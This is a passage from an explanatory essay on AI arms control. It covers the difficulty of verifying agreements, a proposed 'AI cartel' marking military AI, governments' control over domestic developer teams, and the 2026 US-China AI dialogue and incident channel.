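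Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that its traditional approach suits AI. Civilian and military AI systems look nearly identical, and both are becoming part of everything else a country does. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's army, but one who examines an AI model's code and training data could discover military weaknesses and commercial secrets. States would therefore refuse the access needed to make an agreement trustworthy.

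Their objection is strongest against a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to find out what each system is for. A limit on the size of training runs would not require this. Brundage thinks governments could verify rules for the few most advanced systems, though not for the many smaller ones. But inspectors might still have to see sensitive code, and most of the technical methods for protecting it need years of development.

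Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. This would make it easier for members to see what their rivals were arming themselves with. Companies might join to win government contracts, but that incentive would not reach a volunteer group that modifies a public model, and a state with a secret project would leave off the marks.

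### When a state cannot speak for its developers

An international agreement binds governments, which then have to control the developers on their territory. In the constructed example, a government would have considerable influence over the fourteen university teams, because they use public computing centres. It could also license the twenty teams in firms. The six volunteer groups rely on donated time from cloud companies, some of which may be abroad. Making certain research illegal would deter many people. Scher informally guesses that a worldwide ban with credible enforcement would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

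Even an honest government would probably fail to stop everyone. If each of the forty teams has a 95 percent chance of obeying the agreement, there is only a 13 percent chance that all of them do. A rival that discovers one violation has therefore learned little about whether the government is cheating. It would learn more from how the government responds. An agreement could require the government to investigate within a fixed period and let foreign inspectors question the team. A government that had secretly ordered the work would find this harder to accept than one that had failed to prevent it. The agreement could also tolerate minor violations and reserve serious penalties for a pattern of them, so that one disobedient team wouldn't end the agreement.

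### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took an early step in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In 2025 Mueller recommended that the two countries look for other common interests in reducing AI risks. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The different names may reflect diplomatic habit, but they also fit the evidence that Beijing focuses less on superintelligence than Washington does.

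An incident channel would let an American official ask Beijing about a suspicious data centre before deciding that it was a threat. The answer might be false, but she could compare it with other evidence, and a refusal to answer would also be evidence. The channel would help her less with the forty teams, because Beijing might truthfully say it didn't know about them.
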